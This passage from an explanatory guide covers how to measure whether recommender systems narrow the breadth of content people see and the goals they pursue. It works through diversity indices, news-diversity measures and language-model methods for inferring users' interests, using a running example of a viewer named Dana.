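A popularity-ordered list is the same for everyone, so comparing a recommender with it helps show what personalisation adds. A recommender can easily beat the list on collective diversity, because the list directs everyone to the same few items. The list is less useful for judging individual breadth, since the most popular items may cover many genres or few.

A random sample of items reflects what the catalogue contains and does not depend on anyone's history, but it is a very demanding baseline. If 2% of a site's videos are about football, a random page of twenty will usually have none. Compared with that, Dana's page on Tuesday, with seven football videos, was already heavily skewed, although it still covered everything Dana came for. Comparing a page with a random one measures how selective the system is, and a useful recommender has to be selective.

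A tester can also ask people what they want. Dana might ask for equal parts accordion, election and football, and the tester could measure how much the actual page differs from that mix. This baseline directly accounts for whether the user wanted the focus, but it cannot isolate the recommender's effect. Ashton and Franklin (2022) also warn in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people may misreport their preferences or answer differently when the wording changes.

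Inferring what people want from their past behaviour avoids the questionnaire but brings back the feedback loop. For example, *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *calibration* score for news that compares the topics on a list with the topics the user has read before. A score of 0 means a perfect match. By Sunday, Dana's page would match the week's reading quite well, because both are heavy on football.

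### When narrowing is a harm

Measuring a 30% fall in someone's breadth doesn't show whether the fall is bad. The democratic argument that it is bad concerns news. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) sets out what different theories of democracy would require of a recommender. In participatory theories, citizens take an active part in politics, so they need to know the main interests and opinions in society, whether or not they would have clicked on them. In deliberative theories, people form their views by comparing them with opposing ones, so a good recommender shows each reader ideas that challenge their own. Liberal theories require much less of a recommender. Citizens may spend all day on entertainment, provided they hear about crises and know enough to vote. Under critical theories, which the paper covers only briefly, a recommender should give more attention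 to marginalised voices.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned these theories into measures, and a good score under one theory can be a bad score under another. Their *fragmentation* score runs from 0, when all users see the same news stories, to 1, when they see entirely different ones. A liberal recommender should score fairly high, because its users specialise as they please. Participatory, deliberative and critical recommenders should score low, so that the public has a common agenda. The theories also differ on which opinions to show. A participatory recommender should show opinions in proportion to how common they are, a deliberative one should give them equal space, and a critical one should favour opinions that usually get little space.

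Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of democratic theory to the media company. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) describes a system that lets its operator tune the mix of perspectives to a chosen theory, but according to *Diversity of What?* (2024), few organisations have managed to put diversity into practice as a democratic value. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) criticises researchers for relying on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignoring agonism, which treats lasting conflict as a proper part of politics. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) points out that privacy may matter more than diversity when measuring diversity requires detailed records of what marginalised groups read.

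The argument from autonomy does extend to hobbies, though none of this obliges Dana to watch cookery videos. Sunstein worries that recommenders will serve the tastes people already have instead of helping them form new ones. Pariser worries that people will decide badly if they cannot see the alternatives. On this view, a choice is fully someone's own only if they knew of the alternatives and could have taken them. Helberger adds that users often cannot see how a recommender selects what it shows them. The autonomy argument therefore mainly concerns focus that people did not choose or cannot leave, and reachability is a better test of that than breadth.

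Someone who repairs accordions for a living, on the other hand, may want a page that shows only accordions. Helberger calls this an "expertise bubble" and argues that it can serve a liberal democracy, which relies on experts to define issues before anyone decides them. Marginalised groups may also need a space of their own before they find the courage to speak in public. Pushing variety on such users assumes that a platform or an editor knows better than they do what they should read, and liberal writers have long accused the media of patronising audiences in this way. Helberger warns that even in a participatory theory of democracy, there is a fine line between educating people and manipulating them.

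This defence is strong for the accordion repairer, who chose the focus and could change it, but weaker for Dana, who never asked for sixteen football videos. The charge of paternalism is also weaker when the existing system already steers people towards whatever they will probably click. The democratic argument, however, does not depend on consent, because in a participatory theory a citizen who freely ignores politics still lets other citizens down. More data cannot settle that disagreement, so a tester should state which argument the test relies on.

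### Preferences about preferences

To assess changes in taste, Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning which preferences they would like to have. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. A recommender that helped someone who wanted to like exercise enjoy it would have changed a preference in a way the person welcomed. One that changed people's tastes against their wishes, or kept them from acquiring a taste they wanted, would be doing harm even if clicks went up.

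The questions have to be fairly exact, because people can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to be rid of it. A tester would need to ask separately whether Dana likes football, is glad to like it, wants to like it as much next year, and minds how the taste developed. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that the system show people what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and ask whether it is right.

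But a recommender could shape meta-preferences too. After a year of football videos, Dana may sincerely be glad to have become a football fan. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system required to respect meta-preferences could first change them and then change people's preferences with apparent permission. They still expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

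A tester can reduce the problem by recording people's answers before the test and asking a randomly chosen group with a different feed the same questions. If the two groups' answers diverge, the feed has influenced the standard by which people judge it. This method is of little use for people who have already used the system for years. It also doesn't settle whether to trust Dana's earlier answer or the later one, since people learn what they care about by trying things.

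### A specification to fill in

A tester can record these decisions on five lines. The period should suit the layer. A week was long enough for football to take over Dana's home page, but it is too short to show whether Dana gives up the accordion. The threshold for concern should be a number. Stray and colleagues give the example of counting an article as amplified if over 10% more people see it than under the baseline. Without a threshold, a test on millions of users will nearly always find some narrowing, because even trivial differences are statistically detectable in a sample that large.

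The threshold also depends on which argument about harm the tester relies on. For the democratic argument, the tester might set a limit on the share of voters who saw no election coverage in the final month, which needs no baseline. The example below uses the argument from autonomy and invented figures.

| Line | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Exposure, consumption, goals or reachability, and what to count | Exposure: topics among the first 20 videos on the home page |
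| Population | Whose breadth, and whether individual or collective | Individual breadth of adults who searched for music lessons in the past three months |
| Baseline | The comparison, and how to obtain it | A random tenth of the same people, with personalisation turned off |
| Period | When measurement starts and ends | From two weeks before the change to twelve weeks after |
| Threshold for concern | How much loss, for how many people, and why it would be harmful | The share of people with fewer than five topics is at least 10 percentage points above the baseline, and most of them say they did not want that focus |

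## Measuring the breadth of content

The measure specified for Dana's site is the number of topics among the first 20 videos on each person's home page. To measure such a page, a tester first sorts the videos into categories, or chooses a rule for how similar any two are. The tester then computes each category's share of the page and combines the shares into a single index. Any one page partly reflects chance, so the tester needs to put an interval around the index before comparing it with the baseline. The same steps work for what people watch, read, hear or buy.

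### From videos to shares

The categories can come from the platform, human coders or a language model. The tester has to apply the same categories in the same way to the page and its baseline, because relabelling alone can make a feed look broader. A large "other" category is also a problem because it counts unrelated topics, such as chess and train journeys, as one.

Some items belong to several categories. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) review 53 papers in *Calibrated Recommendations* and find that researchers usually split such an item equally, so a film with four genres counts as a quarter of a film in each. Measures of consumption also depend on whether they count videos or time. If Dana watches three ten-minute football reels and one thirty-minute accordion lesson, football makes up 75% of the videos but half of the time.

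Suppose Dana's page on Sunday has sixteen videos about football, two about the accordion, one about the election and one about cookery. The shares are 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A viewer in the comparison group has eight, six, four and two videos on the same topics, which is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

### Coverage, entropy and the effective number

*Category coverage* is the number of categories that appear, divided by the number available. Both pages cover 4 topics, which is 8% if the site has 50. Coverage is easy to explain, but it counts a topic with one video the same as a topic with sixteen.

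*Entropy* takes the shares into account. It is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of category i. It is 0 when everything is in one category and largest when all the shares are equal. The comparison page has an entropy of 1.28 and Dana's has 0.71. These figures are hard to interpret, and their scale is misleading. If someone goes from 16 equally watched topics to 8, they lose half their topics, but entropy falls by only a quarter, from 2.77 to 2.08.

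The *effective number*, D = exp(H), fixes this by undoing the logarithm. It is the number of equally used categories that would give the same entropy. The comparison page has an effective number of 3.6 and Dana's has 2.0, so Dana's page is about as diverse as one split equally between two topics. Going from 16 equally used topics to 8 halves the index, as it should.

The *inverse Simpson index*, 1/Σ pᵢ², is also an effective number, but it gives more weight to the largest categories. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two items picked at random from the page, with replacement, are on the same topic. It is 0.30 for the comparison page and 0.655 for Dana's, so their indices are 3.3 and 1.5.

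These measures all belong to one family, the Hill numbers. *Measuring the effect of collaborative filtering on the diversity of users' attention* (Godinot and Tarissan, 2021) gives their formula as Dₐ = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1 − a)). The higher the order a, the less the small categories count.

| Order | What it gives | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 80, 10, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of categories present | 4 | 4 |
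| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| ∞ | One divided by the largest share | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The choice of order can change the conclusion. Godinot and Tarissan trained a standard music recommender on the records of 100,000 listeners, using 1,000 tags such as "country" and "grunge" as categories. They calculated what each person's listening would look like if the person played the recommendations as much as their own songs. Even ten recommendations added many new tags, so the count at order 0 rose readily, but the inverse Simpson index rose for only about 61% of listeners. The index fell for one person who already played mostly country and got mostly country recommendations, even though these included some unfamiliar tags and would have counted as broadening if only coverage were measured.

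The order 1 figure is a sensible default, with the plain count beside it. It also has a convenient property when categories have subcategories.

### Where the Gini coefficient misleads

The Gini coefficient measures inequality between counts. If xᵢ is the count for item i, n is the number of items and x̄ is the average count, then G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄). Across the four topics, G is 0.25 for the comparison page and 0.58 for Dana's, so in this example a higher figure means a narrower page.

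A low Gini coefficient (G) can be a misleading sign of breadth when n, the number of items, includes only those a person consumed. Suppose one listener plays two songs five times each. The counts are equal, so G is 0. Another listener plays one song 20 times and 19 others once each, so G is 0.46. The first listener's lower G suggests broader listening, although the second heard ten times as many songs. The effective numbers of songs, 2 and 8.4, rank the two correctly.

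Entropy divided by its maximum for the categories a person used has the same fault. Someone who splits their time equally between two topics gets a perfect score of 1.

Counting the unplayed songs as zeros helps when the catalogue is small. For a catalogue of N songs of which a person played n, the coefficient becomes 1 − (n/N)(1 − G). With 100 songs in the catalogue, the two listeners score 0.98 and 0.89, which correctly makes the first the narrower. With a million songs, both score above 0.9999, too close for the difference to be useful. The whole-catalogue version is better suited to collective diversity, where thousands of people's lists are pooled. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, counting how many users see each product and including the products that nobody sees.

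### How fine the categories should be

Suppose sport takes up 40% of a page in both January and June, and three other topics take up 30, 20 and 10%. In January the sport is football, tennis, cricket and athletics in equal parts, and in June it is all football. The effective number of broad topics is 3.6 in both months. If each sport counts as a separate topic, the effective number falls from 6.3 to 3.6.

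At order 1, the entropy over subcategories equals the entropy over broad categories plus the average entropy within each broad category, weighted by that category's share. In January that is 1.28 + 0.4 × ln 4 = 1.83, and exp(1.83) is the 6.3 above. A tester can therefore work out how much of a loss of breadth happened between topics and how much within them.

In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) looked for this kind of hidden narrowing on a large Chinese short-video platform. They call it a *deep* filter bubble, as when someone's sports videos narrow to football and then to one team. For a year they followed 400,000 people who had joined on the same day, covering 400 million interactions. Each video had a label at three levels, with 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and just over 500 at the finest level. They computed coverage at every level for each week.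 They left out videos that people skipped immediately, so the study comes closer to measuring consumption than exposure.

Over the year, coverage fell at the broadest level, rose somewhat at the middle level and stayed roughly flat at the finest. People ended the year with fewer broad interests but explored more kinds of content within them. The paper's discussion section describes the top-level bubble as expanding, which is easy to misread as people seeing more.

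Coverage itself was low at the finer levels, where typical users saw less than a tenth of the categories, compared with about a fifth of the broad ones. The gap is partly arithmetic, because people who never watch cookery cannot see any of its subcategories, and someone who watched sixty videos in a week, each in a different category, would still cover only about 12% of the finest level. Low coverage at that level is therefore weak evidence that a recommender has narrowed what people see.

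Sukiennik and colleagues also classed users as inside a bubble if they saw fewer categories than the median user that week. This measure can identify who sees fewer categories than others, but it cannot show that the range is narrowing for users in general. No more than half of users can be below the median, even if everyone sees only a quarter as many categories as before.

Measuring the same lists at different category levels can give opposite results. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the entropy of a recommender's toy suggestions fell over 41 middle-level categories but rose by about 50% over 191 finer ones. Each list had only five products, so a single product could change the entropy a lot. A tester should measure breadth at two or more levels and choose the main one to fit the harm in question. For news, "politics" is too coarse a category if the concern is which parties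 people hear from. For someone learning the accordion, a split by composer is probably too fine.

### How different the categories are

Godinot and Tarissan cite Andy Stirling's division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly they are used) and disparity (how different they are). Hill numbers measure variety and balance but not disparity, so they treat football as no more different from an election than from tennis.

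Researchers who build recommenders have usually measured disparity within a list. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) add up the similarity of every pair of items in the list. This sum grows with the list's length, because 10 items form 45 pairs and 20 items form 190, and most later work uses the average distance per pair instead. Neither measure depends on the order of the items.

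If two videos have a distance of 0 when they share a topic and 1 when they don't, the average distance is the proportion of pairs on different topics. That proportion is 140/190, or 0.74, for the comparison page and 69/190, or 0.36, for Dana's. It is nearly equal to 1 − Σ pᵢ², so the average distance adds little to the Simpson index unless distances can also take values between 0 and 1.

When the distances dᵢⱼ between categories are graded, breadth can be measured with Rao's quadratic entropy, Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ. With the same shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% as before, Q is 0.70 if the categories are completely different, because every distance between them is 1. If the categories are four sports, each at a distance of 0.2 from the others, Q is 0.14. The formula 1/(1 − Q) converts these values to effective numbers of 3.3 and 1.2, so the four sports together count as little more than one topic.

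Someone has to choose the distances, so a tester should check whether the result holds under different choices. Average distance can also overstate diversity when content is concentrated at the extremes. Suppose a news feed has equal parts left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, with a distance of 1 between left and right and 0.5 from either to the centre. Q is 0.44. If the feed drops the centre and splits equally between left and right, Q rises to 0.50, even though the reader has lost one of the three categories. The tester should therefore also report an ordinary effective number, which falls from 3 to 2.

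### Measuring without categories

The lists of numbers that matrix factorisation gives to items are one kind of *embedding*, in which similar items point in similar directions. A tester can use an embedding to measure breadth without labelling the items.

The best-known measure of this kind is the generalist-specialist score, which Ashton Anderson and colleagues applied to listening on Spotify in 2020. The centre of a person's taste is the average of the vectors of everything they played, weighted by the number of plays. The score is the average cosine similarity between the songs and that centre, with the same weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so a pure specialist scores 1 and generalists score lower. Two people who each divide their plays equally between two songs both have an effective number of 2, but the person whose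 songs are 20 degrees apart scores 0.98 and the person whose songs are at right angles scores 0.71.

When all the vectors have the same length, the square of the score is the average similarity over all pairs of plays, so 1 minus the square is the average cosine distance, known as Rao's Q. The score is much faster to compute than average distance because the program compares each song with one centre instead of with every other song. It has the same weakness with extremes.

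Embeddings can capture a move from soft rock to death metal that a label such as "rock" would miss, and they work for catalogues with poor labels. But a change in score from 0.71 to 0.76 does not show which kinds of music someone stopped hearing, and few people could say whether it is large. The recommender also influences any embedding learned from which items the same people consume. If the system keeps showing accordion videos to football fans, the two topics will move closer together in the embedding, and a page that mixes them will start to score as narrow. Godinot and Tarissan similarly point out that distances computed from listening records mix differences between songs with differences between their audiences.

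Companies retrain their embeddings regularly, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The tester should use one embedding throughout, preferably one trained on data from before the test. Listing the categories that gained and lost share also helps, even if the labels are rough.

### Short records look narrow

Suppose two people like the same 100 topics equally and pick videos at random. On average, one who watches 20 videos sees 18 topics, and one who watches 200 sees 87. Coverage makes the first person's tastes look far narrower than the second's, even though they are identical.

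The effective number has the same bias, but to a lesser degree. With K categories and n items, the entropy of a random sample is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2n), if n is large enough for most categories to appear. For true shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the effective number averages about 3.3 in samples of 20 videos and nearly the true value of 3.6 in samples of 200.

This bias may explain a result in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025). Over seven days, people who watched fewer than three videos a day became more likely to have below-median coverage, while the likelihood for more active people was stable. The paper interprets this as a sign that heavy users do not necessarily have limited tastes. But someone who watches two videos a day is almost certain to have low coverage.

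The usual remedy is to compare equal numbers of items. The tester draws, say, 50 items at random from each person's record, computes the index, repeats this many times and takes the average. The iTunes study similarly sampled people's later purchases down to the earlier number. *PersonaAct* (2026), which used automated agents with fresh accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili, measured the number and entropy of categories in successive windows of 50 videos, and both fell as the agents watched more. Equalising removes any breadth that people gained by watching more, and it excludes anyone with fewer than 50 items. If volume changed during the test, the results should include the index both with and without equalising.

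Windows should also cover similar stretches of time, so fifty videos from one evening should not be compared with fifty from a month. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes TikTok users who saw a narrow cluster of topics within a session but a much broader set over the long term, because the clusters changed.

The confidence interval should count each person as one observation, because videos on one page depend on one another and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Suppose 400 people with personalisation have an average effective number of 3.1, and 400 without it have 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2²/400 + 1.2²/400), or 0.085, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.33 to 0.67. For a figure without a simple formula, such as the Gini coefficient of a whole group, the tester can use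 a bootstrap, which means drawing people at random with replacement, recomputing the figure, repeating this a thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results. A bootstrap does not correct the bias from short records.

Even if the interval excludes zero, the recommender may not have caused the loss of diversity if the groups also differ in other ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* that entropy, coverage and the share of the top genre all mix the system's influence with the user's taste. In their simulation, making users more adventurous slowed the loss of diversity more than replacing the recommender did.

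### Calibration against a person's own past

The baseline can also be a mix of categories instead of a single number. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten would have seven romances and three action films.

Suppose a viewer wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. A recommender trained only for accuracy may offer this viewer ten romances and no action films. Steck estimated from MovieLens data that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be picked as the tenth most popular. But this viewer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to want a romance as an action film, so the tenth romance is still slightly more likely to be picked than the most popular action film.

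To measure the mismatch, Steck uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C = Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a category's share of the person's past and q is its share of the list. A perfect match scores 0. The formula breaks down if a category is missing from the list, so Steck replaces q with 0.99q + 0.01p. For the viewer above, a list with five films of each kind scores 0.08, one with nine romances and one action film scores 0.15, and one with ten romances scores 1.13. The measure is therefore very sensitive to losing an interest altogether, which suits a test for narrowing. (Steck also uses it to re-order lists, which makes it part of a remedy.)

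A page can have a perfect calibration score and still be narrow. Suppose 80% of what Dana watched last month was football, and three other topics made up 10%, 5% and 5%. A page with those shares has a perfect score of 0, but its effective number of topics is only 2.0. A page with five videos on each of the four topics has an effective number of 4 but a poor calibration score of 0.66. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach likewise warn that calibration can reduce diversity for people whose history covers a single theme, and that old preferences may no longer apply. The feedback loop may also have shaped the history that calibration tries to match.

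Steck addresses this by blending the user's past mix, p, with a second mix, p₀, that includes every category: β·p₀ + (1 − β)·p. The second mix could be equal shares or the average over all users. For example, if there is a fifth topic that Dana has never watched, using equal shares and β = 0.2 gives a target of 68, 12, 8, 8 and 4%, with an effective number of 2.9. The formula doesn't determine β, so the tester has to justify the chosen value.

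### Divergence measures for news

The news scores for calibration and fragmentation are two of five that Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues proposed in 2020. The five originally used different scales, and most ignored the order of the list, although readers are much more likely to notice the first article than the tenth. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) and its extended version (2024) redefined all five using one formula.

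Each measure compares the mix on the recommended list, Q, with a reference mix, P. For calibration, P comes from the reader's history, and for fragmentation, it comes from another reader's list. For the other three, P comes from all available articles. *Activation* compares how emotional the articles are, *representation* compares which political actors or viewpoints they mention, and *alternative voices* compares how often they feature people from minority groups.

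An article in position r gets a weight of 1/r to account for order. Suppose a list has four articles, one mentioning the opposition and three the government, and the day's coverage as a whole has the same ratio. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The opposition article has 48% of the total weight if it comes first and 12% if it comes last.

The distance between P and Q is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, using base-2 logarithms. The distance from P to Q is the same as from Q to P, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.20 when the opposition comes first and 0.14 when it comes last. Without the weights, it would be 0 in both cases. The distance has no sign, so a tester needs the weighted shares to know whether the opposition got too much or too little prominence.

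A high divergence score can be desirable. *D-RDW (2025)*, which proposes a news recommender, aims for large divergences in representation because the articles in its dataset mention some parties more often than others, and a list that matched the dataset would reproduce that imbalance.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on reading data from MSN News. Topic calibration, where a lower score means a closer match with readers' histories, was 0.57 to 0.58 for four neural recommenders and 0.66 for a random list. The useful part of the scale was therefore short, and a score of 0.57 did not necessarily mean a poor match. Using subcategories instead of topics raised the average score from about 0.6 to about 0.8 without any change in the lists. Average distance within a list, computed from the words in the articles, was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all four recommenders, so it barely distinguished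 them.

Sample size affects these measures too. Readers with longer histories had lower calibration scores. When the researchers added each reader's earlier lists to the current one, the neural recommenders' scores fell by 0.06 on average, but the random recommender's fell by 0.03. About half of the apparent improvement may therefore come from longer lists, which are more likely to include the small categories. Testers can easily check for this effect by also scoring a random list of the same length.

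The labels limit what the scores can mean. To measure alternative voices, the program counted anyone it could not link to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, which the researchers call a large oversimplification. Vrijenhoek's *RADio-* has since provided simpler code for computing the measures, but a tester still has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

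## Measuring the breadth of the goals people pursue

In the month when Dana gave up the accordion and the election and started watching cookery, train journeys and tool restoration, the effective number of topics in Dana's viewing rose, but the number of goals fell from three to one. To detect that loss, a tester needs to know what people are trying to achieve, which a viewing log doesn't record.

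### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

The same behaviour can serve different goals. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) describes someone who researches a city they have never visited, updates a spreadsheet to see whether they can afford the move, and texts their partner about schools. This person may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. More data will not always show which. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) borrows the term *inversion problem* for the gap that arises when software models what people do but not the mental state that led them to do it.

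A tester can ask people about their goals, infer the goals from logs, or infer them and let people correct the result.

### Asking people

Researchers can survey people about what they are using a site to achieve. They can also have people record their goals in a diary after every session, before they forget why they watched something. A diary takes more effort, though, and answering so often may remind people of goals they would otherwise have neglected.

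Christakopoulou and colleagues also asked a representative sample of adult internet users in the US how many journeys they pursued and for how long. Roughly 7 in 10 of those who had recently pursued a journey they valued had one to three at once, and the rest had four or more. Half said one of their journeys had lasted over a year. Far more respondents relied on search than on the feed, so a tester who logs only what people do with recommendations will miss a lot.

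Most people have so few goals that small errors matter. If someone has three goals and the tester overlooks one, the person appears to have lost a third of them.

People also struggle to put their goals into words. In follow-up interviews with nine respondents, one first said "gardening" and only later described designing hydroponic systems for small spaces. A questionnaire with a list of topics would have recorded "gardening" and might have grouped this person with people who wanted greenhouses for cold climates. Open questions with a follow-up work better, but few testers have the resources to ask them of thousands of people.

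### Extracting interest journeys from a log

Google's method for finding journeys in a log starts by describing each item with terms of one or two words. The terms come from the title, the description, the searches that led people to click on the item, and similar text. A model trained on human ratings scores each term from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the item.

The program then goes through one person's history item by item and compares each item's terms with the combined terms of every existing cluster. If the cosine similarity to the nearest cluster is at least 0.1, the item joins that cluster and the program updates the cluster's terms. Otherwise the item starts a new cluster. At the end, the program discards clusters with only one item, and a language model names each remaining cluster based on its titles, for example "playing the ukulele as a beginner".

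Suppose Dana has a cluster with the terms "accordion" (0.8) and "beginner" (0.6). A video with the terms "accordion" (0.9) and "bellows" (0.4) has a similarity of 0.73 to the cluster and joins it. A video on reading music, with the terms "sheet music" (0.9) and "piano" (0.4), has a similarity of 0 and starts a new cluster, although Dana watched it for help with the accordion.

Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the clustering on 5,000 playlists that users had made for learning. They mixed two playlists into one artificial history and had the program separate them again. It produced 2.42 clusters on average, close to the true number of two, with a recall of 0.82. Two methods that put every item on the platform into the same fixed clusters for all users had recalls of 0.29 and 0.16. The test was easier than separating real histories, because two playlists picked at random are usually about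 unrelated subjects. In real histories, about 40% of the items matched nothing else the person had watched. Some of these items may be the start of a new goal, but the program would discard them.

The number of journeys also depends on the threshold. At 0.05, the program put one person's public transport videos into a single journey, while at 0.1 it split them into three: public transport in general, transport in London, and transport simulation games. The researchers chose 0.1 because the resulting journeys looked most coherent to them.

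The language model produced the best names when the researchers gave it each cluster separately, and worse names when they gave it a whole history and asked it to find the journeys too. The researchers mostly judged the names with automatic scores of similarity in meaning, so the 2023 results don't show whether people recognised the journeys as their own.

### What replaced the 2023 models

LaMDA and PaLM, the models that wrote those names, are now outdated. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that runs live on a video platform with billions of users. They used the 2023 clustering to prepare training examples, had a large model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) write the labels, and trained a much smaller one (Gemini Nano) to imitate it. Clustering still made the labels more specific. Given a plain list of one person's videos, a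 model produced only "bengali tv shows", but given the clustered list, it named the individual series.

Wang and colleagues also asked thousands of users about the labels. They showed each user three videos from one cluster and, if the user remembered the videos, the cluster's label. Over 80% said that the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in seeing more on the subject. These are good results for labels of topics, but the researchers didn't ask users why they had watched the videos. Someone planning to emigrate could rate "Portuguese for beginners" as extremely close even though it doesn't identify that goal. When users were dissatisfied, it was mostly because the software had missed a main interest, given too much weight to occasional viewing, listed an interest they no longer had, or repeated itself.

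Other platforms do something similar. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest clusters keywords from people's searches, their activity and the boards on which they save things, then uses separate models to name each journey and predict its stage. Boards are useful evidence because people have already grouped the items themselves. (Prompts to AI assistants may be better still, since people often write what they are trying to do.)

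A label for someone's interest can be convincing but lack support in the log of their behaviour. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a test from Meta, counts an inferred interest only if enough of the person's behaviour supports it, such as two relevant videos that they liked or saved, or three that they watched for a long time. On histories assembled from real users' behaviour, the best-scoring model found only about 60% of the interest categories that at least one of the tested models could verify. Every model missed real interests more often than it produced false ones, so an inferred list is likely to be too short, at least once the tester has removed duplicates.

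### Letting people correct the inferences

Meta shows Instagram users some of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. In *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without personal interest, and 29% had been passing interests. Both mistakes are hard to detect from viewing logs, because the person did watch the videos.

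The high accuracy partly reflects what Meta chooses to display. In a separate test, requiring at least three supporting events for each interest raised the share of correct entries from 70% to 77% but cut the share of known interests retained from 46% to 29%. Such a threshold may be sensible for a screen that people have to read, but it is a poor choice for measuring breadth because it removes the small and new interests whose loss the tester wants to detect.

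Corrections also change what people see. When Instagram users added interests, the average user received a matching video for about 80% of those interests later the same day. A tester who wants to measure goals without influencing them should collect corrections outside the live system.

The interests on these lists are still closer to topics than to goals. Zhao and colleagues tried to infer motives instead. Their software takes screenshots of a person's computer for at least four days, and a language model turns these into factual observations. A second model groups each day's observations and proposes motives that might explain them, then repeats the process on the proposed motives from different days. One observation can support several explanations. For example, a lot of administrative work suggests overcommitment if the person has also volunteered for more, but procrastination if important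 tasks remain unfinished.

Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Some statements came from this method and others from an earlier one that records facts and preferences. The inferred motives scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine raters this is weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. In a second study with twelve people, an AI assistant that used the inferred motives proposed actions that met people's underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and were just as useful in the moment. The motives therefore seem to contain information that a description of the task lacks.

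Many of them are not goals, though. For example, the statement that someone pursues many commitments without a clear focus may be true and interesting, but a tester can't learn from it what the commitments are. The software's output also included judgements, such as that one participant's cooking with friends was in harmful tension with research. The participant agreed about the tension but not about the harm.

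Tempo, a program by Sapkota and colleagues, comes closest to what a measure of goals needs. It also works from screenshots. It records single operations, such as a search, and combines them into actions with an immediate purpose. It then groups actions into recurring activities, and activities into *strivings*, a term from the psychologist Robert Emmons for lasting personal pursuits. Before it starts, people answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, recent changes and priorities. Afterwards they can reword, move, merge or delete its inferences, and the program must preserve those edits in later rounds.

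Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of its strivings as at least somewhat accurate. Versions without the twelve questions did nearly as well on accuracy. The questions made more difference to whether a striving reflected people's priorities and not just what they happened to do. On that measure, 87% of ratings were positive with the questions and 73% without them. People found it much easier to correct a striving when they could see the activities and actions behind it than when they saw only screenshots, though two people still preferred the screenshots, partly for their simplicity.

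However, a person's agreement doesn't prove that an inferred striving is accurate. Some participants accepted flattering strivings without checking the evidence, and Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, in which people read vague descriptions as uniquely their own. Others could tell that a striving was wrong but not what should replace it. To check for unwarranted agreement, a tester could include a few strivings inferred for other people and see how often participants accept them.

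### The effective number of goals

To measure breadth from these parts, a tester can first list each person's goals, ideally by asking an open question, then inferring more candidates from the log and letting the person correct the combined list. The tester then estimates what share of the person's attention each goal receives, splitting an item between goals if it serves more than one, and calculates the effective number of goals from these shares in the same way as the effective number of topics. The tester should leave viewing with no identifiable purpose out of the shares but report how much of it there is. Winding down counts as a goal if the person says it is one.

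Large surveys show that many people pursue lasting goals on these platforms, and that software can write labels for their interests that most of them recognise. The evidence that software can infer long-term goals comes from small studies lasting about a week. The effective number is a standard measure of diversity, but using it to count goals is a proposal, as are the rules below for separating goals and deciding when someone has abandoned one. A tester should try the measure and the rules on a small group and check that two people applying them to the same records get similar numbers.

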